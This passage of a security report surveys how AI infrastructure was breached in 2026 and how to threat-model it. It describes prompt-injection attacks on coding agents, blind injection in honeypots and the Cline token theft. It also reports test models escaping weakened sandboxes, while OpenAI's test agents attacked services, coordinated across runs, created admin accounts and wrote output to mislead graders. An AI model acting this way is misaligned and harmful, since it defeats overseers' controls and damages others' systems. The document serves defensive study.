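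These attempts are confirmed, but the study doesn't establish whether any targeted agent obeyed. Direct evidence that hidden text can steer an agent on the live site comes from a harmless case. The software company Fleet hides text in its form for proposed changes asking agents to name their tool and model, and an agent did so in the example Nakibly and Babo checked.

They also replayed the 43 attacks against five models with imitation tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, carried out all or part of eight (19%), and the other four models carried out none. Luna carried out none when the hidden text was removed. Small models are a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new bug report, so Luna's result may be the most relevant.

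Claude Opus 5.5 resisted partly by returning no answer in 22 of the 43 runs. Returning no answer protects the project's secrets, but it also lets a stranger stop the agent from doing its job. Six of its runs without the hidden text also produced no answer, so the attack was not the only cause.

### The stolen token at Cline

The search would have missed the flaw behind the best-known case, because an attacker could have exploited it through the visible title of a bug report. On 21 December 2025, Cline set up an agent to sort new bug reports. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the agent had access to a shell and that anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing a report. The security company Aikido had published a warning about this kind of setup 17 days before Cline introduced it.

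Adnan Khan, one of the researchers who had entered PyTorch's build system, found the flaw. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he describes testing it on a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude ran his code in every attempt. The agent's runner could not change Cline's source code and had no publishing credentials, but it shared a build cache with the nightly publishing job, which had them. An intruder could therefore move from the runner to the publishing job by poisoning the cache, as the Ultralytics attacker had done.

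Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline acted only after he published it on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong publishing token for npm, the JavaScript registry. On 17 February someone used the still-active token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. That version remained available for about eight hours. Cline says no malicious code reached users.

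The attacker may well have got in by planting text in a bug report, but neither account identifies such a report. Khan saw signs that someone had poisoned the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he published the flaw. He calls the agent the most obvious route but says the actual route is unclear. Cline describes how an attacker could have used the agent but cites no record of anyone doing so. The two accounts do establish that a route through the agent was open for seven weeks and that someone obtained a publishing token.

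### Blind prompt injection in Wiz's honeypots

Wiz saw signs of prompt injection on decoys running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, which are tools for building agents, chat services and automated tasks. It calls the method "blind" because the attackers did not need to see the agent's reply. They tried to make the agent run a command that looked up an internet address they controlled. From the lookup, they could tell that the command had run and on which target. They then had the machine fetch further instructions from a public text-sharing site, and the successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner.

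Wiz inferred the prompts from the processes that ran on the decoys and from published attack guides, so the prompt in its report is a reconstruction. The records are good evidence that attackers ran commands, but weaker evidence that they did so by prompting a model. On Flowise, for example, anyone who can edit an agent can often run code directly.

### ExploitGym

No outsider planted instructions in the July 2026 evaluation incidents. ExploitGym measures how well agents can exploit software flaws, which partly determines how much damage they can do on their own.

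*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent receives an input that triggers a known flaw. It must turn that input into an attack that runs code without permission, and prove it by retrieving a secret from the target. Another AI agent then checks whether the attack used the intended flaw.

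At publication in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved the most tasks, 157 (17%), followed by GPT-5.5 with 120 (13%). Both had one attempt of up to two hours at each task. The targets' standard protections were off, as were the filters that normally block hacking requests. When the researchers turned the protections on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved, Mythos Preview solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards a working attack.

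The scores exclude attacks that succeeded through a different flaw from the one in the task. These account for 69 of the 226 secrets Mythos Preview retrieved and 90 of the 210 GPT-5.5 retrieved. Excluding them matters for a fair test, but an intruder can use any flaw that works. However, the tasks are easier than a real intrusion because they supply a known flaw and an input that triggers it.

The May results are already out of date. All the models in the original experiments, including some given six hours per task, solved 239 tasks between them. By the time of the July incidents, OpenAI's models alone had solved 700, all but 198 of the tasks. OpenAI may have allowed more attempts or scored them less strictly, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

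### Tests in weakened sandboxes

Anthropic tests whether models will break out of a sandbox, not just whether they can, by running them in one it has deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

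The fall probably doesn't reflect weaker hacking skills, because the new model is also better at finding vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). The result also matters to the general public, because Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

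The 3.1% rate measures how often Mythos 5.2 uses an opening that the testers left for it. It does not mean that the model escapes from one sandbox in 32, because it does not measure how often ordinary sandboxes have such openings, though some do. During outside testing of an earlier version, Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

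Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, since a model might be more careful when it suspects a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers tests at Irregular in which Claude made the opposite mistake.

### From test results to real intrusions

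Mythos 5's results depended heavily on the test setting. In UK AISI's tests, it took actions beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about half its rate in the weakened sandbox, but the two tests counted different actions under different conditions, so neither gives a general rate of misbehaviour.

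Simulated tools can also wrongly predict whether an attack would work. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live results for 69 ways of attacking a build pipeline, 14 of which worked. AgentDojo, the best of the three, missed 10 of the 14 working attacks and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the other 55. The other two simulators missed all 14, mainly because they did not reproduce the files and settings on a real build runner. They still matched the live results 80% of the time, more often than AgentDojo, because most of the attacks fail.

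Real attackers can change their methods after a failure, while most tests replay a fixed set of attacks. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a research review, warns that motivated attackers may do better than benchmarks suggest and that the most skilled may never be detected.

We also can't infer much about the number of intrusions from a success rate unless we know how many agents are exposed. In September 2026 Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that mention Anthropic's coding agent, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. All of their attacks required a workflow that lets a stranger start the agent without a maintainer's approval, but they did not count how many of these files allow that.

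## Stolen credentials, suppliers and staff: what breach statistics add

Companies that build AI also run payroll and sales software, hire contractors and have offices. An intruder can get in through any of these without touching a model, a dataset or an agent. The large annual breach reports measure how often this happens to companies in general, and three incidents in 2026 involved such routes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

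### How intruders get into companies in general

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that attackers first got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches and by using stolen credentials in 13%, and that the researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to attackers' use of AI.

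Third parties, such as suppliers, played a part in 48% of breaches, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). That is a 60% increase, which implies a share of about 30% the year before. The 48% overlaps with the other figures, because a breach that starts with a flaw in a supplier's software can count both as an exploited vulnerability and as a third-party breach, so it doesn't show that suppliers are a more common way in than unpatched software.

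Mandiant's ranking is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Prior compromise (10%) and stolen credentials (9%) ranked behind exploits and voice phishing, according to SecurityWeek. Google (2026) reports that email phishing fell from 14% in 2024 to 6%.

Prior compromise means that an intruder took over access that somebody else had already gained. The median time between the first entry and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This category is awkward for a study of how attackers first get in, because it records how the second group got in but not how the first did.

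Two IBM reports give different leading causes of security incidents. For the *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, the research firm Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). Phishing came first for the fourth year in a row, alongside supply-chain compromise and the abuse of valid accounts, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. But among the incidents that IBM's security team X-Force observed in 2025, exploited vulnerabilities led with 40%, according to TechIntelPro's *IBM X-Force 2026* (2026).

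| Report | Cases | Leading ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Over 22,000 breaches from many contributors, November 2024 to October 2025 | Exploited flaws 31%, stolen credentials 13% |
| Mandiant | Its own investigations in 2025 | Exploited flaws 32%, voice phishing 11%, prior compromise 10%, stolen credentials 9%, email phishing 6% |
| IBM, breach-cost report | 602 breached organisations, March 2025 to February 2026 | Phishing first |
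| TechIntelPro, on IBM X-Force | Incidents that X-Force observed in 2025 | Exploited flaws 40% |

The two IBM reports cover nearly the same period, so their results probably differ because they count different companies' breaches and rely on different people to identify the cause. Staff at a breached company may remember a deceptive message more easily than they can reconstruct how someone exploited a server. Companies may also call in specialists mainly for breaches they can't explain themselves, and phishing is often easy to explain.

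### AI systems in the statistics

IBM's figures, unlike Verizon's and Mandiant's rankings, include a count of breaches of AI systems. More than 20% of the 602 organisations in its breach-cost report had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, according to IBM (2026). That would be at least 120 organisations.

All 602 had suffered some kind of breach, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of all companies have had an AI system attacked. The figure also describes what the attackers targeted, whatever route they took, so it would presumably include a thief who logged in with a stolen password and copied a model.

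eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives some detail about causes. Many of the AI incidents came from weaknesses in connected programming interfaces, cloud settings and the management of AI tools, and not from flaws in models alone. The 2025 edition found much the same, with attackers typically coming through the AI supply chain, compromised applications, programming interfaces or plug-ins, as American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* reports. IBM also puts the average cost of a prompt-injection attack at $5.89 million, against $4.99 million for all breaches. Some organisations must therefore have reported such attacks, but an average cost doesn't show how many.

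Among organisations with AI incidents, 92% lacked adequate controls on access to their AI systems. This figure is hard to interpret without the matching share for organisations that had no AI incident. If 90% of those also lacked the controls, missing controls would explain very little about which organisations had incidents.

### Leaked logins and keys

X-Force also counted more than 300,000 ChatGPT logins stolen by infostealers, according to Intelligibberish's *IBM X-Force 2026* (2026). An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords from an infected computer, like the malware in the fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face. The thieves took these logins from users' machines, so the count is not evidence that OpenAI was breached. Someone who buys a login can read the owner's conversations, which may include source code or passwords, but does not get access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

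Keys that programs use are more dangerous, because they can let a thief run models at the owner's expense or change files on a platform such as Hugging Face.

Raw counts of leaked keys are a poor guide to risk because a cancelled trial key adds as much to the count as an administrator's key. LiteLLM's master key would have added only one to the count in May 2026, yet it led to the malicious release in October. A useful measurement would record whether each key still worked and what its holder could do with it.

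### Anthropic's business software

On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. Neither company has named the vendors or the flaws.

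According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems, but said that source code, model weights and customers' conversations with Claude had remained inaccessible. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day.

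Anthropic also switched off the third-party software and notified federal authorities, according to *Pesquisadores acessam sistemas da Anthropic em 12 horas* (Batista, 2026). The company found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the same flaws.

Cathedral did the work under Anthropic's programme for outside security testing, but the two companies dispute whether its researchers followed the disclosure rules. Anthropic says Cathedral left some of its testing out of its account and overstated the national security implications. Cathedral replies that it kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice. Outsiders can't judge the severity without knowing which products were involved, and both companies have an interest in how serious it looks.

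Chowdhary concludes that every company that buys software has the same exposure, whether or not it builds models. That is true of how attackers get in, but the agents also found internal discussion of unreleased technology, and an earlier case at Anthropic suggests how useful such background information can be.

### Claude Mythos through a vendor

In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a group of outsiders from a Discord channel devoted to unreleased AI models gained access to the restricted model. According to The Slop, a news site relaying Bloomberg's reporting, they guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. They then got in with the credentials of someone at an outside contractor and kept using the model.

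According to Tom's Hardware, the group that found Mythos learned Anthropic's naming formats from material stolen from Mercor, the recruitment company whose attackers got in through LiteLLM. If so, the March attack on LiteLLM also helped a group other than the one that carried it out.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that its own systems were compromised. The outsiders could have used the model without breaking into Anthropic's systems, because a contractor's login already gave access to the model.

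### A listening device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's technical progress.

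On 9 October the authorities arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and the company dismissed him. According to the criminal complaint, security cameras recorded him about half a dozen times in September near the conference room, which he was not authorized to use. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) adds that a camera OpenAI then installed in the room filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint does not explain why he might have wanted the recordings.

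On 6 November the former OpenAI engineer pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. A judge later ordered his release on a $1 million bond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

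The charge does not involve gaining a foothold in a computer system, so most breach surveys would probably leave the case out. Employees already have accounts and building passes, so a ranking of how attackers get in is a poor measure of what staff could take.

### Is AI infrastructure mostly breached by ordinary means?

Much of the evidence supports this view. Mandiant attributes the great majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to "human and systemic failures" and does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. SecureWorld interprets IBM's results similarly, as familiar problems with identity, programming interfaces and cloud settings around a valuable new target. TechIntelPro reports that X-Force saw a 44% rise in attacks on public-facing applications, mainly because of missing authentication.

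The cases at AI companies often fit this pattern too, and the following ones required no unusual insight into how models work. Outsiders reached Mythos with a contractor's login, and Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic through office software. The October attack on LiteLLM started with a key that nobody had cancelled, and Wiz found that nearly a tenth of the LiteLLM gateways it tested accepted an example password.

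However, the surveys are weaker support than they look, because few of the companies in them run a model hub or a training cluster. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of Verizon's 22,000 breaches were at companies that do, and that 60 of those began in software that loads or runs models. Such software would be the main way into AI infrastructure but would account for only 0.3% of the breaches in the survey.

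The surveys also end too early to cover the compromises of LiteLLM, the attacks on Marimo and the intrusion at Hugging Face. Verizon's data stop in October 2025, Mandiant's in December 2025 and IBM's breach-cost data in February 2026. Verizon (2026) notes that its data predate the latest frontier models.

The claim also conflates the type of weakness with its location. Hugging Face's dataset loader evaluated an outsider's template, which is an old and well-understood mistake, but an ordinary company doesn't have a service that opens strangers' datasets while holding production credentials. Patching quickly would not have closed that route, because the flaw was in the platform's own handling of uploads. Stronger passwords would not have closed it either, because anyone with an account could upload. A defender who heard only that the means were ordinary might have looked for the weakness in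 the wrong place.

The evidence therefore supports the claim for types of weakness, and probably for the kinds of business systems that AI companies use in common with other companies. It does not establish the claim for the machines that load models and datasets, because nobody has published a representative sample of intrusions into those machines.

Disclosure practices may further skew the public record towards intrusions into ordinary business systems. Many breach-notification laws apply to personal data, so a company that loses its staff records often has to tell people, as Mercor did. A company that finds a cryptocurrency miner on its GPUs can often remove it without telling anyone. Security firms that sell protection for AI software have the opposite effect when they publish the attacks they find on it.

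Outsiders also did much to reveal the three incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Cathedral published its own findings, journalists reported the access to Mythos, and prosecutors unsealed the complaint against the engineer. Anthropic itself disclosed its models' break-ins during tests, but only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records, and it declined to name the companies involved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

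## Threat models for AI infrastructure

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong in a particular system and who could cause it. A company needs one to decide what to protect, because breach statistics only describe how intruders got into other organizations' systems.

A threat model usually has five parts. Assets are the things worth protecting, such as model weights or a cloud key. Adversaries are the people or programs that might go after those assets, with whatever skill, money and access they have. Entry points are where an adversary can put something into the system, and trust boundaries are the lines that this input then crosses. Assumptions are what the designers take for granted.

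Much of the trouble comes from assumptions about who can be trusted. Ray's developers assume that everyone who can reach a cluster is trustworthy, which fails when someone exposes the cluster to the internet. LiteLLM's developers assume that administrators are trustworthy, which fails when someone runs an old version of the gateway without a master key. Documenting these assumptions lets whoever installs the software check whether they hold.

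Few companies write a threat model from scratch, because they can take parts of it from published frameworks. These frameworks were written for different purposes, and none covers everything.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, and ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

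The July 2026 release from MITRE ATLAS (2026) contains 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and about 68 case studies. In September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies that helped develop or update more than 45 of the entries. ATLAS also now publishes new releases monthly, so its growth does not measure a rise in attacks.

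Seven techniques come under initial access.

| ATLAS technique | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain compromise | Malicious hardware, software, data, models, container images or agent tools | The poisoned LiteLLM packages |
| Valid accounts | Stolen passwords and keys | The contractor's login that gave outsiders access to Claude Mythos |
| Exploit public-facing application | Flaws in software that outsiders can reach | Marimo's unprotected terminal |
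| Phishing | Deceiving staff, sometimes with AI-generated messages or voices | A message that tricks a data scientist into giving up a login |
| Drive-by compromise | Luring a person or an agent to a prepared web page | An agent that fetches the page while researching a question |
| Evade AI model | Fooling a model that guards something | A deepfake that passes a face check at login |
| Prompt infiltration via public-facing application | Planting text where a model will later read it | Hidden orders in a bug report to Gemini CLI |

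Under ATLAS, planting malicious instructions for a model to read is initial access, and the model following them is a later stage, execution. Separating the stages helps defenders see more than one place to stop an attack. In one case study, researchers planted instructions in GitHub content that a workflow passed to Claude. The workflow could run Claude's shell commands in a sandbox with the secrets removed, but its file-reading tool worked outside that sandbox and returned an API key. A defender could have stopped this attack by keeping strangers' text away from the agent or by confining the file-reading tool.

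Each technique also has a maturity label. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means testers have shown it on a realistic system, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. Malicious software, data, models and agent tools are "Realized", while malicious hardware is only "Feasible". The labels help readers set aside speculative threats, but they don't show which entry points attackers use most, because a single incident is enough for "Realized".

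Threat models can also lag behind events. The July release labels the poisoning of container registries "Demonstrated". But in October attackers published a malicious LiteLLM image through the project's official pipeline, which looks much like a real case of such poisoning.

### RAND's security levels

ATLAS describes what attackers do but gives little detail on how capable they are. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, mostly at the US research organisation RAND, sorted attackers into five grades by what they can bring to a single operation. From lowest to highest, the grades are: amateurs; professionals looking for easy targets; criminal syndicates and malicious insiders; ordinary hacking operations by leading states; and those states' top-priority operations.

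Five security levels match the grades of attacker. A developer at level 3, for example, could probably keep its weights from a criminal syndicate but not from a determined state. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the work also lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exposed passwords to armed break-ins. The supply-chain group in Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes outside code that a developer brings into its codebase.

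A task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, is now developing a standard for Level 5 with more than 50 participants from AI labs, government and industry. The task force's *Threat Model* describes an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The first edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls, mainly for buildings, hardware and staffing that a developer must plan years ahead, so it offers little guidance on immediate decisions such as who may open a notebook.

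A second successor, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers a different asset, the knowledge of how to build better models. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads. Someone can steal an insight by overhearing a short conversation or seeing a screen, so a recorder in a conference room, like the one at OpenAI, is a serious threat even if it gives the attacker no access to the weights. The report expands the list of attack methods to 44.

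RAND describes this framework as conditional. It sets out what a developer would probably need to stop a given attacker, and leaves the developer to decide which attacker to plan for. The grades also do not show how often each kind of attacker strikes. Many of the documented intrusions into model servers and notebooks ended in cryptocurrency mining, which does not require a state's budget or a long campaign.

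### Government guidance

The US standards agency, NIST, publishes a general list of security outcomes called the Cybersecurity Framework. A profile adapts that list to one field. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote the preliminary draft of a profile for AI, which NIST opened for comment from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

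Older guidance is more specific about who should write the threat model. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency with partners including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations to demand a threat model from the system's developer and to inspect imported models in a separate, secure zone before using them. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires developers to assess threats to their systems and to keep separate environments for development.

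These documents set duties for an organisation as a whole. A company still has to work out which of its machines they apply to.

### Four surfaces compared

| Surface | MITRE ATLAS | RAND's work on model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook servers | Poisoned example notebooks, and notebooks as a target for intruders already inside | Flaws in machine-learning software, or bad configuration |
| Build runners | Automated pipelines that fetch a poisoned package or container image | Outside code in the codebase |
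| Dataset workers | Malicious data, or a flaw in a public-facing application | Flaws in machine-learning software |
| Evaluation environments | No initial-access technique for the model under test | No grade of attacker for the model under test |

Both frameworks cover build runners reasonably well, because defenders worried about software supply chains long before they worried about AI, but notebooks are harder to classify. ATLAS mentions notebooks as something an intruder reaches after getting in, but in the honeypot records, attackers got in through them. A user of ATLAS would have to classify an open notebook server as a public-facing application, even though its owner may think of it as a private workspace.

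Dataset workers are a bigger gap. ATLAS's entry for malicious data mentions ordinary malware but is mostly about poisoning, in which someone alters training data to change how a model behaves. The entry fits cases where the victim chose the dataset, but a platform's dataset worker opens whatever strangers upload. The advice to inspect files before using them doesn't help much there, because the worker is meant to open uninspected files.

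Both frameworks have a gap for evaluation environments because of how they define an attacker. RAND's grades describe people and organisations trying to reach the weights. Dan Lahav, a co-author of the 2024 work, runs Irregular, and Claude later attacked real organisations while in that company's test environments. Those attacks involved no theft of weights, so even the top grade on RAND's scale would not have ruled them out.

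### The model under test as an adversary

After the incidents in their evaluation environments, OpenAI and Anthropic added to their threat models an adversary that starts inside the security boundary, with a machine and permission to run code.

OpenAI's older controls were meant to address unauthorised outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor records of what a model did on the network. The agents got out by attacking the approved services themselves, which OpenAI does not include in its description of those risks. The new design allows for the possibility that an attacker already controls any one test run, supporting service or machine, perhaps through a previously unknown flaw.

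Anthropic also expanded its threat model beyond the theft of weights and trade secrets to include two more risks: its own models might hack their way out of its systems, and outsiders might use its models or other companies' models to attack it. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

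Defenders can treat a model as an adversary based on what it could do, without believing it is malicious. Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests and found no run that had broken through its sandbox. It did find models using configuration mistakes, though they did not compromise anything outside.

The change also adds assets and entry points to the threat model. The answers to the test become assets because a model may look for them instead of solving the task. Every service the sandbox can reach becomes an entry point, as does the scoring software, which has to read the model's output. OpenAI found models putting malicious code into the evaluator's container and writing output designed to mislead automated graders. None of the tampering it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors used.

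An AI model is an unusual adversary because the defender trains it and writes its instructions. The defender can therefore reduce the model's tendency to attack, and OpenAI measured a large reduction when it ran the model with its product's harness and instructions.

### Many agents as one attacker

OpenAI's agents also worked together across separate test runs. They labelled messages by type, shared tools and resolved conflicting actions on their message board. During the cleanup on 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

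OpenAI concludes that defenders should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, proceeds one step at a time or is limited by how much one person can track. It expects criminals and other attackers to use such groups deliberately.

Suppose 1,000 test runs take place one after another, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding its own way out. If the runs can't communicate, on average one gets out. If the first to succeed leaves instructions that every later run follows, the average rises to about 368. The chance that at least one run gets out is 63% either way, so sharing instructions only increases the number that do. A threat model should therefore list any place where one run can leave something for another, even if it offers no route to the internet.

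The existing frameworks are poorly suited to assessing this attacker. RAND grades attackers by their people, time and money, and it isn't obvious how to grade roughly 700 agents working for a few days.

Counting the techniques an attacker uses is a poor way to judge the risk it poses. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) maps 832 accounts that had misused AI in cyber operations onto MITRE ATT&CK. A state-sponsored group that had Claude do most of the work used 30 techniques, a similar number to many medium-risk attackers, but Anthropic gave it the maximum risk score of 100. In that group's operation, AI chose and ordered the steps with little human help, which ATT&CK did not then list as a technique. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) records new AI-related techniques in October, so this gap may since have narrowed.

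### Did sandbox designers already assume this?

Security engineers can fairly object that the AI companies discovered in 2026 that they had not followed well-known rules. Sandboxes exist to contain hostile code, as Horatau pointed out about browser sandboxes. Cloud companies plan for more than hostile code, because the strangers who rent their machines may be skilled, adapt to what they find and work together. Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident, and colleagues had already proposed safeguards in 2023 for a model that deliberately works against its overseers.

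OpenAI concedes part of this, writing that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that basics such as limited permissions and separated networks matter as much as ever.

An AI agent behaves more like a human intruder than like the code in a typical sandbox. Most malware that analysts open in a sandbox can do only what its author prepared, whereas OpenAI's agents worked out their own attacks on the package proxy. A browser also limits a web page to a narrow set of actions, while a cyber test deliberately gives the agent a command line, hacking tools and many hours. A sandbox that is adequate against fixed code may therefore be too weak to contain an agent.

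The objection is right about the principles, and its strongest point is the comparison with cloud companies. But OpenAI had given many of its test runs the same credential for a shared service, as one might for trusted colleagues, rather than treating them as a cloud company treats strangers. The new threat model mainly changes which programs a developer treats as untrusted, which has large practical consequences.

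### A worked example: previewing uploaded datasets

A hypothetical hosting company has a worker that, like Hugging Face's, previews every dataset a customer uploads. The company no longer runs uploaders' scripts. Most of the evidence for this example comes from the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

**Assets.** The assets to protect include the datasets that the worker is meant to handle and everything else it can access, such as the keys in its settings, other customers' private data, a connection to internal services and every identity that its machine can use.

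A threat model needs a separate entry for each identity. According to OpenAI, one agent at Hugging Face took the temporary credentials of a worker's machine. With these it could look up that machine and its own pod, but the cluster refused its wider requests. Another agent used the worker's service account, the identity that Kubernetes gives to a program, to read the secret that led to administrator rights. A reviewer who checked only the machine's credentials would have thought the worker was well confined.

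**Adversaries.** Anyone with an account can upload a file, so even an amateur can reach the loader. More capable attackers include thieves looking for keys or computing power, a rival who wants a private dataset, and a group of agents searching for one file. The company plans for criminal syndicates and groups of agents, but not for a state's top-priority operation, and records this as an assumption.

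**Trust boundaries.** The upload crosses the first boundary when the loader opens it. The second lies between the worker and the company's internal network. The third, which is easier to miss, is the preview, because whatever the loader reads can leave the company as rows on a public page. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first malicious dataset was uploaded at 04:35 UTC on 11 July, and the worker's secrets came back at 04:38.

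The company has been making three assumptions that proved false at Hugging Face: that a dataset's configuration only describes data, that its list of approved web addresses covers everything the loader can open, and that the libraries for reading files have no serious flaws.

The company can now rank entry points by who could use each one, what they would gain and whether attackers have used it.

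| Rank | Entry point | Who could use it | What it gives them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expressions in a configuration that the loader evaluates | Anyone with an account | Commands on the worker | Used at Hugging Face |
| 2 | References to the worker's own files | Anyone with an account | Any file the worker can read, including keys | Used at Hugging Face |
| 3 | A poisoned package in the worker's software | Someone who can tamper with a package | Commands on the worker | Many attacks through packages, but no known case on a dataset worker |
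| 4 | Memory flaws in libraries that read files | Someone with an account and unusual skill | Pieces of memory, perhaps commands | One flaw used at Hugging Face, with a small yield |
| 5 | Web addresses that the loader fetches | Anyone with an account | Access to internal services | Blocked at Hugging Face by the address list |

Evaluated expressions come first because an attacker who can run commands can usually read the worker's files as well. Ranking poisoned packages third is the most debatable choice, since they have far more known victims than malicious datasets. They rank lower because the attacker has to compromise a package first, and the company has to install it before anyone notices. A company that installs new releases automatically could reasonably rank packages first.

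The order also depends on where the company keeps its keys. If it moved them off the worker, an attacker would gain much less by reading a local file, and the second entry would probably fall below the third. Expressions would stay first, because commands could still use the worker's identity and network connections. The company can use the ranking to decide what to fix first, but it shouldn't leave even the last route open, because a group of agents can try all five at once.

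## Hardening practices and the evidence for them

Security firms, AI developers and governments mostly give the same advice on securing entry points, and little of it is new. But nobody has measured well how much each control helps. Most of the evidence comes from studying known intrusions and working out what would have stopped them.

### Removing code from data

Safetensors stores model weights in a format that can't hold instructions, which eliminates one way for attackers to run code. The drawbacks mainly affect people who need older models or unusual designs, some of which PyTorch's restricted loader rejects.

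A team that needs one of those models can still reduce the risk by opening the pickle file once, on a machine with no keys and no network connection, saving the weights as safetensors, and using only the new file from then on. Any malicious code in the original file then runs only on that machine, where it has no keys to steal.

Dataset loaders need similar treatment. Ending support for loading scripts stopped some datasets from loading and would not have kept out the agents in July. A loader also has to treat every configuration field as plain text or numbers and refuse any reference that leads outside the upload. Scientists who keep raw data in a second file can still upload both files together.

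The argument for these changes is strong because a loader that cannot evaluate expressions will not evaluate an attacker's. However, it rests on how the software works, and nobody has published a count of intrusions before and after a switch of formats. Attackers can also put their code elsewhere, as they did with the script in the fake OpenAI repository.

### Isolating code that has to run

Safe formats do not help with notebooks, build jobs and agents, which exist to run code. A microVM confines such code better than a container, because an attacker who compromises the microVM's kernel still has to find a flaw in the virtualisation software to reach the host.

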